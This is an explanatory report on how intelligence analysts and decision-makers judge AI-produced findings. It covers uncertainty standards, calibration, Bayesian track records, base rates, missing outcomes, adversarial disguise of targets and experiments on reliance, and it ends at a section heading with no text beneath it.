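# Trust in AI-Produced Intelligence: User Engagement, Feedback and Tested Reliability

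## AI findings in intelligence work and the people who rely on them

Intelligence services collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects of concern, and turn it into assessments for decision-makers. In *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes this as delegation. Decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person.

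Intelligence services now use AI systems for part of their work. Software detects vehicles in satellite images, sorts intercepted messages and drafts summaries, and the CIA has used it to produce a report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). An AI finding is a statement about the world that an AI system wholly or partly produced and that someone uses as intelligence, such as "a launcher stands at these coordinates" or "the ministry will probably delay the vote." Operators, such as analysts, watch officers and members of targeting cells, use these findings directly. Decision-makers, meaning commanders, officials and ministers, act on the resulting intelligence and usually never see the AI system. Both groups must decide how much to rely on information that could be wrong. Researchers study how they decide,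 whether working closely with the systems and their developers improves their judgment, and how much reliance the test results support.

### From satellite image to decision

The problem of relying on someone else's reading of a picture is older than AI. In October 1962, American specialists found Soviet missiles in aerial photographs of Cuba. In an interview that the National Security Archive holds, one of them recalled spotting tents about a hundred feet long and things on trailers of about sixty-five feet, which did not belong in ranch country. The team compared them with reference handbooks, with information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, and with photographs of the SS-4 missile in a Moscow parade. Then they gave the film to a colleague with precise measuring equipment.

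Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, also examined the pictures. He saw what looked like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house, according to his account on the quotations page *Robert Kennedy*. "I, for one, had to take their word for it," he later admitted, as quoted in The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*. The specialists had several separate ways to test their finding, and the Kennedys could question them about it.

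An AI detector adds a link at the start of this chain. In an invented but ordinary case, a satellite photographs a forest road. A computer-vision model, which is software that has learned to recognise objects from labelled images, draws a box around a shape, labels it "missile launcher" and gives it a score of 0.87. The imagery analyst who opens the picture relies on the model to have pointed her to the right place, and on its developers to have tested it on similar terrain. She can measure the object and compare older pictures of the same road, but she cannot tell from the image why the score is 0.87 rather than 0.6. She also will not know what the model missed elsewhere in the image unless she searches it herself.

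The imagery analyst's report goes to an all-source analyst, who combines imagery with intercepts, agents' reports and public information. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, says the people who write the assessment are responsible for weighing the AI system's error rates and allowing for its limits. But the all-source analyst mostly has to accept the imagery analyst's reading, along with whatever test results reach him. He can look for corroboration, such as an intercept about a missile unit on the move. A second report based on the same detection would not corroborate the first, however confident its wording.

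SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), based on American and Australian workshops, describes two stages of review for a draft. Colleagues in other teams and agencies check that the text conveys their current views, and supervisors and editors review its argument and writing. Reviewers at both stages can miss a wrong label on an image if the reasoning based on it is sound.

Ministers and commanders are the last to receive an assessment. Hughes and colleagues report that officials expect these readers, who have little time, to take its confidence ratings at face value. The same study proposes deliberately reducing the technical detail in stages. Analysts would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then merge those two into a single rating that feeds into the standard wording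 of the assessment. Ministers and commanders would therefore make the most important decisions with the least information about the system, though they could still ask what else supports the judgment or wait for another satellite pass.

Certain AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. In those cases, perhaps no one has opened the image.

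### Detections, rankings and written text

The type of output a system produces determines what an operator can check. Detections in sensor data, which programmes such as the US military's Project Maven produce, are the easiest to test one at a time because the operator can look at the image. A false detection may take her a minute to rule out. A missed launcher is harder to catch because she has to search images in which the system marked nothing.

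Triage systems rank or filter material so that people read only part of it. The Cipher Brief reports that the US National Security Agency uses automatic speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages to pick out the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, and the FBI uses AI to help prioritise tips from the public. Reading the top-ranked items shows whether they belong there, but not what the items at the bottom contain. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system too closely tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material while the important information is elsewhere.

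The remedy is to read a random sample of what the system rejected, but the sample must be large when important items are rare. Suppose a filter forwards 1,000 of a million messages, and 50 important ones remain among the 999,000 it held back. A reader who samples 1,000 of the rejects has only about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 58,000. A very strict filter may also erode the knowledge analysts need to judge it. Practitioners at the SCSP workshops said that analysts gain expertise by working through marginal material.

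Text from language models needs a third kind of check, tracing each sentence to its source. The CIA's OSIRIS platform, for example, summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) says such a tool must cite the original documents, mark exact quotations, and keep facts apart from descriptions of them. He gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The report might record that the man drove through stop lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street, which are observations, or that he drove "evasively", which is an interpretation. If a summary includes only the interpretation, the analyst cannot test it against what the man did.

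Fluent text also hides analytic work that wasn't done. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a generated assessment with a proper structure and the phrase "moderate confidence", but no record of which source supports which sentence. When a person writes the judgment, a reviewer can ask her how she graded her sources. Even perfect citations cover only what the summary includes, so the analyst has to go back to the documents to find an omission.

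*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) draws another distinction, which applies across all three kinds of output, between results that analysts could in principle have produced themselves, only more slowly, and results that they could not. A linguist can redo a machine translation, for example, but nobody can redo by hand a pattern that an algorithm drew from millions of records. For findings of the second kind, SCSP suggests treating the AI system as intelligence services treat a human source, by judging it on its past performance and the context in which it works, spot-checking its material and looking for corroboration elsewhere.

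### How intelligence services express doubt

Intelligence services had rules for stating uncertainty long before language models, but much of the rules' present form comes from the intelligence failures over Iraq. A 2002 US estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on analytic integrity, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, the common standard for American analysts. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found the same year that key pre-war judgments had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The government then created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office maintains the standards for a profession of over 1,700 analysts, by the Joint Intelligence Organisation's count.

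The American directive dates from 2007. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current text in January 2015 and reapproved it in June 2023, according to the government page *IC Analytic Standards*, and amendments now require agencies to train analysts in it every year. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets five broad standards: analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of tradecraft. The British equivalent, in PHIA's version (2025), has eight: independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

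Both countries tie words for probability to numerical ranges. The British ones come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
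| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to under 100% |

The scales do not quite match. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London.

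Analysts rate the probability of an event separately from their analytic confidence, which describes how well supported the judgment is. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst might write that the launcher probably belongs to a certain brigade, then add in a new sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one image. American analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

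An AI system's score can cause that confusion. The detector's 0.87 is called "confidence" but resembles a statement of probability, and only testing can show whether such scores match how often the detector is right. The analyst cannot tell from the number alone whether the image is a week old or the object is a decoy. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, note in a research plan that it remains unclear how analysts use such figures in practice.

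Intelligence services also grade the sources and methods behind a judgment. The first of the nine American tradecraft rules requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. Most of these questions also apply to an AI system, with training data taking the place of access. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI extended its citation rules to classification models and generative AI. Readers can see from a citation that a model was used, but they also need to know how often that model is right.

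The standards can also be a reason to use AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that leaving AI unused breaches the British requirement to be comprehensive if it yields insights that other methods cannot. But a finding that nobody can trace is hard to reconcile with the requirement to be auditable.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is willingness to depend on a system when it could be wrong. A watch officer trusts a detection system if she is prepared to brief her commander on its overnight results without reopening every image. Reliance is whether she then accepts, checks, changes or rejects a particular finding. Trust and reliance can differ, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. An officer who distrusts the system may still accept its results if she has 400 detections and twenty minutes before the briefing. An officer who trusts it may check them because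 her orders require it.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong findings, as when the officer reports a launcher that is really a timber lorry, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. As an example of under-reliance, Hughes and colleagues describe decision-makers who disregard one AI system's output because a different system recently failed in public.

Building users' trust in an AI tool can help adoption, but their trust should also match how reliable the tool is in each setting. Much official writing treats trust as something to build. McMahon warns that adoption will fail without users' trust, and Hughes and colleagues recommend training to build decision-makers' trust in assessments that draw on AI. More trust can also lead to more errors if a tool's reliability varies. Suppose that 95 of every 100 launcher detections are correct over open desert, but only 60 of every 100 over snowy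 woodland. For every 100 detections in each setting, an operator who accepts everything passes on 5 false launchers in the desert and 40 in the woodland. An operator who rejects everything discards 95 real launchers in the desert and 60 in the woodland. Persuading the second operator to trust the system more, equally in both settings, would recover real launchers but also let in false ones. Accepting the desert detections and checking the woodland ones works better than accepting or rejecting everything.

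Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. It depends on demonstrated reliability, which is how often the system has been right on a stated task, under stated conditions, when measured against known answers. The stakes also matter, since a 5% error rate that an analyst can tolerate in a weekly survey of vehicle parks may be far too high for a list of targets.

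### Why intelligence is a hard case

Intelligence work often lacks known answers. Another satellite pass may confirm a vehicle sighting within hours, but a judgment about a government's intentions can remain unconfirmed for years. The Iraq estimates could be checked because an invasion let inspectors search the country, and Britain's second major inquiry into the affair, under Sir John Chilcot, reported only in 2016. Sometimes a threatened government reacts to a warning, no attack comes, and nobody learns whether it would have come otherwise. Many questions also concern events with no close precedent, as *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* points out, so there may be no comparable cases from which to compile a record.

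Opponents work to make an AI system's track record misleading. Many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a parked aircraft as a plane when there are tyres on its wings, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said in remarks reported in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. A detector that scores very well on ordinary photographs may therefore do badly on the aircraft an enemy most wants to hide. The enemy can also change the disguise once developers have adapted to it, so any test result is reliable only for a limited time.

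Secrecy makes such failures slow to fix. A developer without the right clearance cannot look at the image that the model got wrong, and an operator may not be allowed to describe it. The operator also may not learn what data the developer used or how the model performed in tests. Developers may still receive ratings and clicks, but these record whether a user liked a finding rather than whether it was true.

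## How much trust a record of correct findings can justify

An analyst who has seen a detector get 18 out of 20 launchers right has some reason to believe its next alert. How strong that reason is depends on how many findings the record contains, whether the next case resembles them, how rare launchers are in the area, and whether she would have heard about the mistakes. Engineers and psychologists developed many of the relevant concepts while studying autopilots and factory controls, and the calculations need only elementary probability.

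### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, draws on accidents and experiments with much simpler machines than today's AI systems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and as only one influence on reliance, alongside workload, time and the operator's confidence in her own skill.

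Besides calibration, they use two terms for the fit between trust and a system. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. The detector is right 95% of the time over open desert and 60% over snowy woodland. An operator who rates her trust in it at 80 out of 100 in the desert and 75 in the woodland has poor resolution, because her trust drops far less than the detector's accuracy. Specificity is whether someone trusts the right function at the right moment. An operator with high specificity might trust a system's vehicle detector but not its translations, and trust the detector less on a foggy morning without waiting for its monthly average to fall.

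People who readily trust machines are not necessarily worse at noticing when a machine fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting to a system's actual performance, but they call for more research.

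Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in a system: performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A record of correct findings covers only performance, so it doesn't show that a detector built to find parked vehicles is suitable for moving ones. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information also tends to be fragile.

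Trust can match reliability by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) therefore call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would change the trust. A generous budget, for example, may pay for both an accurate model and a polished interface. A user who trusts the system because of the interface would go on trusting it if someone replaced the model with a bad one. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test along the lines of measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, the model's ability did not produce it.

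They also want developers to state exactly what a user may depend on the system for, which they call a contract. For the launcher detector, the contract might be that the system marks at least nine in ten uncovered launchers in clear daylight images. Overall accuracy can be a poor contract. A model that is right only half the time may still be useful if users can tell when it is right, and a model with 90% accuracy is awkward to use if its errors look like its successes.

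Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on a track record is trust in the evaluation that produced it. The evaluation justifies trust only if its cases are correctly labelled and resemble future cases, conditions have not changed much since, and its metric captures the behaviour promised in the contract. Developers can choose the cases in a test set, but these only approximate real use. Operational data are more realistic, but nobody controls which cases appear, and the correct answers are often missing.

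### What a short record supports

Suppose for now that the evaluation is sound. Each finding is right with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and the analyst starts with a uniform prior: she considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After s correct findings and f wrong ones, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of each value proportional to

p^s × (1 − p)^f

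This is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

For 18 correct out of 20, the distribution of the detector's reliability has a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86, and its central 95% runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.97. There is about an 18% chance that the reliability is below 80%. A record of 180 correct out of 200 is also 90% correct, but the mean is about 0.90, the interval narrows to roughly 0.85 to 0.93, and the chance of a reliability below 80% is under one in a thousand, which is low enough to rule out a mediocre system.

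*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, warns against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and its sample code starts from the same uniform prior. For 18 out of 20, the approximation gives an interval from 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which implies no uncertainty about the system's accuracy after only twenty successes.

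A spotless record needs its own calculation. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

Sixty findings without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 findings without a mistake, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the tolerable error rate is very low, as it may be for a list of targets, an operator will rarely have personally seen enough cases to establish that the system meets it.

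Intelligence findings are often less independent than these formulas assume. Two hundred detections may come from ten satellite images, and one layer of haze can spoil all the detections in an image. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 20 detections per image and a correlation of 0.3, 200 detections carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The interval around a 90% record then widens to roughly 74% to 96%.

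### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can produce mostly false alerts even when its error rates have been measured precisely. For example, a region might have 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. A detector that marks 95% of launchers (its sensitivity) and 5% of other vehicles (its false-alarm rate) would mark 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, would be correct.

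In general, if a share b of the vehicles are launchers, the share of alerts that are correct is

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

If a developer tests the same detector on a set in which half the vehicles are launchers, 95% of its alerts will be correct. Both this figure and the 16% are accurate, so an operator who hears "95%" needs to know what share of the test vehicles were launchers. For 80% of alerts in the region to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.24%.

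Only 5 of the 9,410 vehicles that the detector did not mark are launchers, so an unmarked vehicle is almost certainly harmless. An operator can reasonably doubt each alert and still rely on the detector when it leaves a particular vehicle unmarked, although even five missed launchers may be too many.

Independent corroboration can repair much of the weakness. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the detector, makes its mistakes independently, and examines the 590 marked vehicles. It marks about 90 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 78% of the vehicles marked by both are launchers. A second model trained on the same images might make many of the same mistakes, so its agreement would add much less.

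### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

Most systems attach a score to each finding, which could help an operator decide which ones to accept. Calibrated confidence means that the scores match the frequency of correct findings:

P(finding is correct | score = c) = c, for every score c

Of the findings with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Testers usually sort findings into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each band by its number of findings:

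ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |share correct in band k − average score in band k|

Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct findings from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(score of correct > score of wrong) + ½ P(scores equal)

A value of 0.5 means that the scores separate nothing, and 1 means that they separate the two groups perfectly.

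A system can have either good calibration or good discrimination without the other. Suppose 80 of 100 findings are correct. One system gives every finding a score of 0.80. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so an analyst with time to recheck 20 findings can't use the scores to choose which ones. A second system gives the correct findings 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.90. It discriminates perfectly, and she can catch every error by rechecking the 20 findings with the lowest scores. But someone who takes its scores literally will expect about 10% of the findings scored 0.90 to be wrong, when all of them are. Developers therefore have to measure both properties, on cases like the ones operators will meet.

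Calibration also depends on how common the target is. If developers calibrated the launcher detector's scores on a test set that was half launchers, the scores will be too high in a region where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, even if the images look the same.

### When a finding is good enough to act on

An alert that is 16% likely to be correct may be worth acting on. It depends on what the errors cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the finding is correct, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when

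(1 − p)F < pM, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

A commander is considering a strike on a vehicle that the detector has marked. He assigns 50 units of harm to destroying a lorry and killing its driver, and 20 to leaving a real launcher alone. On those values, a strike does less expected harm only if the probability that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 50/70, or about 71%. The alert gives a probability of only 16%. The units stand for judgments that he and the law have to make. The formula gives only the probability that his own valuations require, and the law of armed conflict may forbid a strike even when that threshold is met.

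Usually he can also check the alert first. If a drone flight costs 1 unit and settles the question, he should send the drone when p is between 1/20 (5%) and 1 − 1/50 (98%). Below that range he does better to ignore the alert, and above it to strike at once. A detector can therefore be very useful for deciding where to send drones even if most of its alerts are wrong.

These thresholds work only if p is the actual probability that a finding is right. If the system gives a score of 0.99 to findings that are right 90% of the time, a commander who trusts the score will skip the check and accept an expected loss of 5 units to save 1. An organisation that sets a minimum score in advance, for example in accreditation, makes the same calculation for all its users, including those whose losses differ from those it assumed.

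### Measuring reliance as a decision

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can't do that reliably unless they already know the answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the definition also leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

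Guo and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's own judgment differs from the system's recommendation. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person goes with the system:

γ = P(final decision = AI recommendation | AI recommendation ≠ human judgment)

They then compare the person's results with those of a decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. In an invented example, an analyst and a detector disagree about 100 images, 50 of open ground and 50 of snowy woodland, and one of them is right about each image. She ends up accepting the detector's answer for 40 of the open-ground images and 30 of the woodland ones, choosing at random within each terrain.

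| Rule for settling the disagreements | Correct, open ground | Correct, woodland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the detector | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Always keep the analyst's judgment | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Accept the detector on open ground only | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Accept it 70 times, in the best places | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| What the analyst did | 37 | 23 | 60 |

The better of the two fixed rules gives 60 correct answers, and an ideal decision-maker who knew only the terrain would get 80. The possible gain from combining the analyst and the detector is therefore 20. The analyst got 60, so she captured none of it. She accepted the detector 70 times where 50 would have been best, and even perfect choices at that rate would have cost her 8 correct answers. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss and express it as a share of the possible gain, here 8/20, or 40%. The other 12 answers, or 60%,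 are discrimination loss: she accepted the detector in the wrong places. (This is the person's discrimination between good and bad advice, as distinct from the discrimination of the system's scores.)

The distinction matters for training, because telling this analyst to trust the detector less would address the smaller problem, whereas telling her that it does badly in snow would address both. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions. Participants also accepted its answers more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but the reliance loss was very small. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even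 ideal decision-makers gained little by consulting their own judgment, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the system.

Researchers have not agreed on this framework. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, and finds three competing views of what appropriate reliance is. It also concludes that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide limited evidence about trained analysts.

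Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach for many real decisions. They draw on decision theory to separate small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. In their example, a hiker in fog follows an AI tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there from a storm, and slips. The tool was reliable about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for choosing a path. Benk and Sokol argue that Guo and colleagues' method works only when someone has already defined the decision.

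In intelligence, the objection applies most strongly to judgments about intentions. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is close to a small-world question, so a record of past detections is directly relevant. When a minister asks what a neighbouring government will do, the most important contribution may be to identify an option nobody had listed, which a score for accuracy on the listed options would not measure. Analysts can still turn parts of the problem into questions that can be checked, such as whether troops will cross a border by June, and record how often the system answers them correctly. That record can support trust in the system's forecasts on such questions, but it is little evidence of how well the system chooses what to forecast.

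### Records with missing outcomes

Everything so far assumes that the user learns whether each finding was true. In intelligence she often learns this for only some findings, and those may differ from the rest.

Suppose a system produces 100 findings and 80 are right. The user later learns the truth about 60 of the right ones and only 2 of the wrong ones. Since 60 of those 62 findings were correct, the user concludes that the system is right 97% of the time. This could easily happen with vehicle detections. When the detector is right, a second satellite pass often shows the launcher again, and the analyst records a confirmed success. When it is wrong, the second pass shows an empty clearing, and the analyst may reasonably suppose that the launcher has moved and record nothing.

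If r is the true share of correct findings, and the truth emerges for a share u of the correct ones and v of the wrong ones, the record will show

r × u / (r × u + (1 − r) × v)

In the example this is 0.60/0.62, or about 97%. The record is accurate only if u equals v. If they differ, a longer record does not help, because after 10,000 findings the user would still see about 97% and be much more certain of it. Even at 62 outcomes, the Bayesian method from the 18-out-of-20 case gives an interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.99, which excludes the true value of 0.80. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for the missing cases.

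The bias can also make a system look less reliable than it is, because a missed attack makes headlines and a correct judgment that nothing would happen goes unnoticed. If the truth emerged for 20 of the 80 right findings and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, the same system would seem right 57% of the time.

One safeguard is to keep unresolved findings in the count. If 60 findings were right, 2 were wrong and 38 are unresolved, a user can conclude only that the system was right between 60% and 98% of the time. That range is much less precise than the 97% obtained from the resolved findings alone, but it includes the true rate. A better safeguard is to choose some findings at random before anyone knows how they turned out, and to pay for the work needed to settle them, such as another satellite pass or a patrol. Forty findings chosen this way would be more informative than hundreds that happened to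 be resolved.

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, a 2024 philosophical paper, holds that a degree of belief in a system's trustworthiness is justified only if it comes from a reliable method of assessment. By that standard, the user who believes the 97% figure is unjustified, even if she calculated it correctly and the system happens to be that good. A user with no outcomes at all is in a worse position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of an AI adviser only when they received explicit feedback on the true answers.

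### When a record stops applying

*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024) calls trust based only on past performance naïve, because it assumes that the future will be like the past. An operator can sometimes tell when that assumption fails.

A change of task or region can lower a system's reliability even if the system itself stays the same. If 90% of the launcher detector's work is over desert and 10% over snowy woodland, it will be right about 92% of the time overall. If the unit moves north and the proportions reverse, that figure drops to about 64%. An operator could have predicted the drop from separate records for each terrain, but not from the overall figure alone. However, splitting the record leaves fewer cases in each part, so the interval around each accuracy estimate is wider. An operator with 200 desert cases and four woodland cases knows almost nothing about how reliable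 the detector is over woodland.

Model updates are harder to handle, since the new version may share most of its behaviour with the old one. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who writes that after every upgrade of his word processor his trust in many of its functions becomes tentative again. An analyst can express such caution by counting each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the old version was right in 180 cases out of 200 and she gives each case a tenth of its weight, the record counts as 18 out of 20, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.97. If the new version then gets 15 of its first 20 findings right, her estimate becomes 81% with the discount, compared with 88% without it. No formula gives the right discount, but it should be heavier after a complete retraining than after a small repair, so the operator needs the developer to tell her what changed, or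 at least that something did.

An adversary who adapts is worse than either, because he looks for the cases in which the system fails. Suppose a detector finds 98% of uncovered launchers but only 40% of those under a certain kind of netting. If the enemy nets one launcher in twenty, the detector finds about 95% of all launchers, but if he later nets every launcher, it finds only 40%. Thousands more tests on uncovered launchers would have made the 98% estimate more precise without revealing this weakness. The enemy may even prefer to leave the detector's record undamaged for a while. Intelligence services have long let double agents pass on true but unimportant information to build their credibility, and an enemy who understands a detector could likewise leave old launchers in plain view and hide the new ones.

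The formulas for small samples all assume that past and future cases come from the same source. Against an opponent, a more useful test is to have an in-house team try to deceive the system and count how often the team succeeds. That success rate is still only a lower bound on what a cleverer opponent could achieve.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI systems cannot be trusted on the main accounts of trust between people, because they have no emotions and cannot be held responsible for what they do. They do satisfy what he calls the rational account, which concerns only predictions of performance, but he regards that as a form of reliance, not trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives similar reasons, citing the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trust means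 relying on another's goodwill, and the political theorist Russell Hardin, for whom it requires believing that the other person has taken one's interests as their own. On these views, an analyst whose detector fails may be disappointed but has not been betrayed, so it would be enough to ask how reliable the detector is.

Defenders of the word "trust" reply that people speak of trusting objects all the time. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, gives the example of someone who trusts her own well-maintained car and distrusts her neighbour's, which has not passed a safety test in years. The reply argues that a theory on which she is mistaken needs to justify that conclusion. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) take a psychological approach in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They write that even if trust in AI is strictly a conceptual mistake, people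 do treat AI systems as social agents. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

Other philosophers have tried to define trustworthiness without requiring goodwill. *Virtues for AI* reports a proposal by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp that an AI system is trustworthy if it fulfils its function. Critics object that such functions are narrow, so a system that fulfils its function may not be trustworthy in general. This is hardly a defect for an operator, who should trust a launcher detector only to detect launchers.

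The critics are right that an operator who treats a detector as a conscientious colleague will expect warnings that never come. A colleague with goodwill who finds a picture too blurred to read will usually say so, and she may phone back the next day if she has second thoughts, but a detector will do neither unless its developers built it to.

But replacing "trust" with "reliability" doesn't settle the main decision. Reliability is a property of the system, and the operator still has to decide whether to depend on it in a particular case, before she knows the answer. The detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate is equally reliable whether 16% or 95% of its alerts are correct, and whether the next step is a drone flight or a strike. Her estimate of its reliability is also uncertain, and its record may leave out the failures. She therefore has to be willing to depend on something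 that could be wrong, and we can call that willingness trust without supposing that the detector has good intentions.

Trust in the fuller sense can still exist between people. Jacovi and colleagues classify trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer as trust between people. Benk and Sokol, borrowing from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, describe acting on an AI recommendation as delegation, one of several strategies people choose to avoid a difficult decision. If intelligence is itself delegation by decision-makers, as Martin holds, then an intelligence service that relies on an AI system is delegating in turn. A minister who accepts an assessment is trusting the service, which can be asked why it relied on the system, can lose its reputation and can be held to account by an inquiry. She cannot hold the system to account in these ways.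 Her trust in the service is well placed only if someone there has tested the system on cases like the one before her and would tell her if it had failed.

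## Experiments on confidence scores, explanations and forced checking

Designers can show users a confidence score or an explanation before they decide whether to accept an AI finding, or make them give their own answer before they see the system's. Researchers have tested all three approaches in laboratory and online experiments. Some affected how often people accepted wrong advice, but they rarely made people's final answers more accurate.

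In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, receives advice from an AI system and then gives a final answer. The researchers know the right answer and control how often the AI is wrong, so they can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

The method also has limits. It works only for questions with known answers, which rules out most judgments about a foreign government's intentions. The participants are mostly students or online workers who spend half an hour or less on the task, and their mistakes harm nobody. Analysts have professional knowledge, colleagues to ask and months to learn how a system behaves. Researchers also make the AI err often, because a system that failed once in 200 cases would give them almost no errors to study. An operator who meets a wrong finding once a month may check less carefully than a participant who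 meets one every few minutes. The percentages in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often analysts accept wrong findings. They are better evidence of how one display or procedure compares with another, though experts could respond differently.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a 2026 paper on real conversations with language models, points out that observational studies like it show the mixture of cues users actually meet, whereas experiments vary those cues under controlled conditions. But conversation records leave out most of what users privately believed and later decided.

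### Confidence scores

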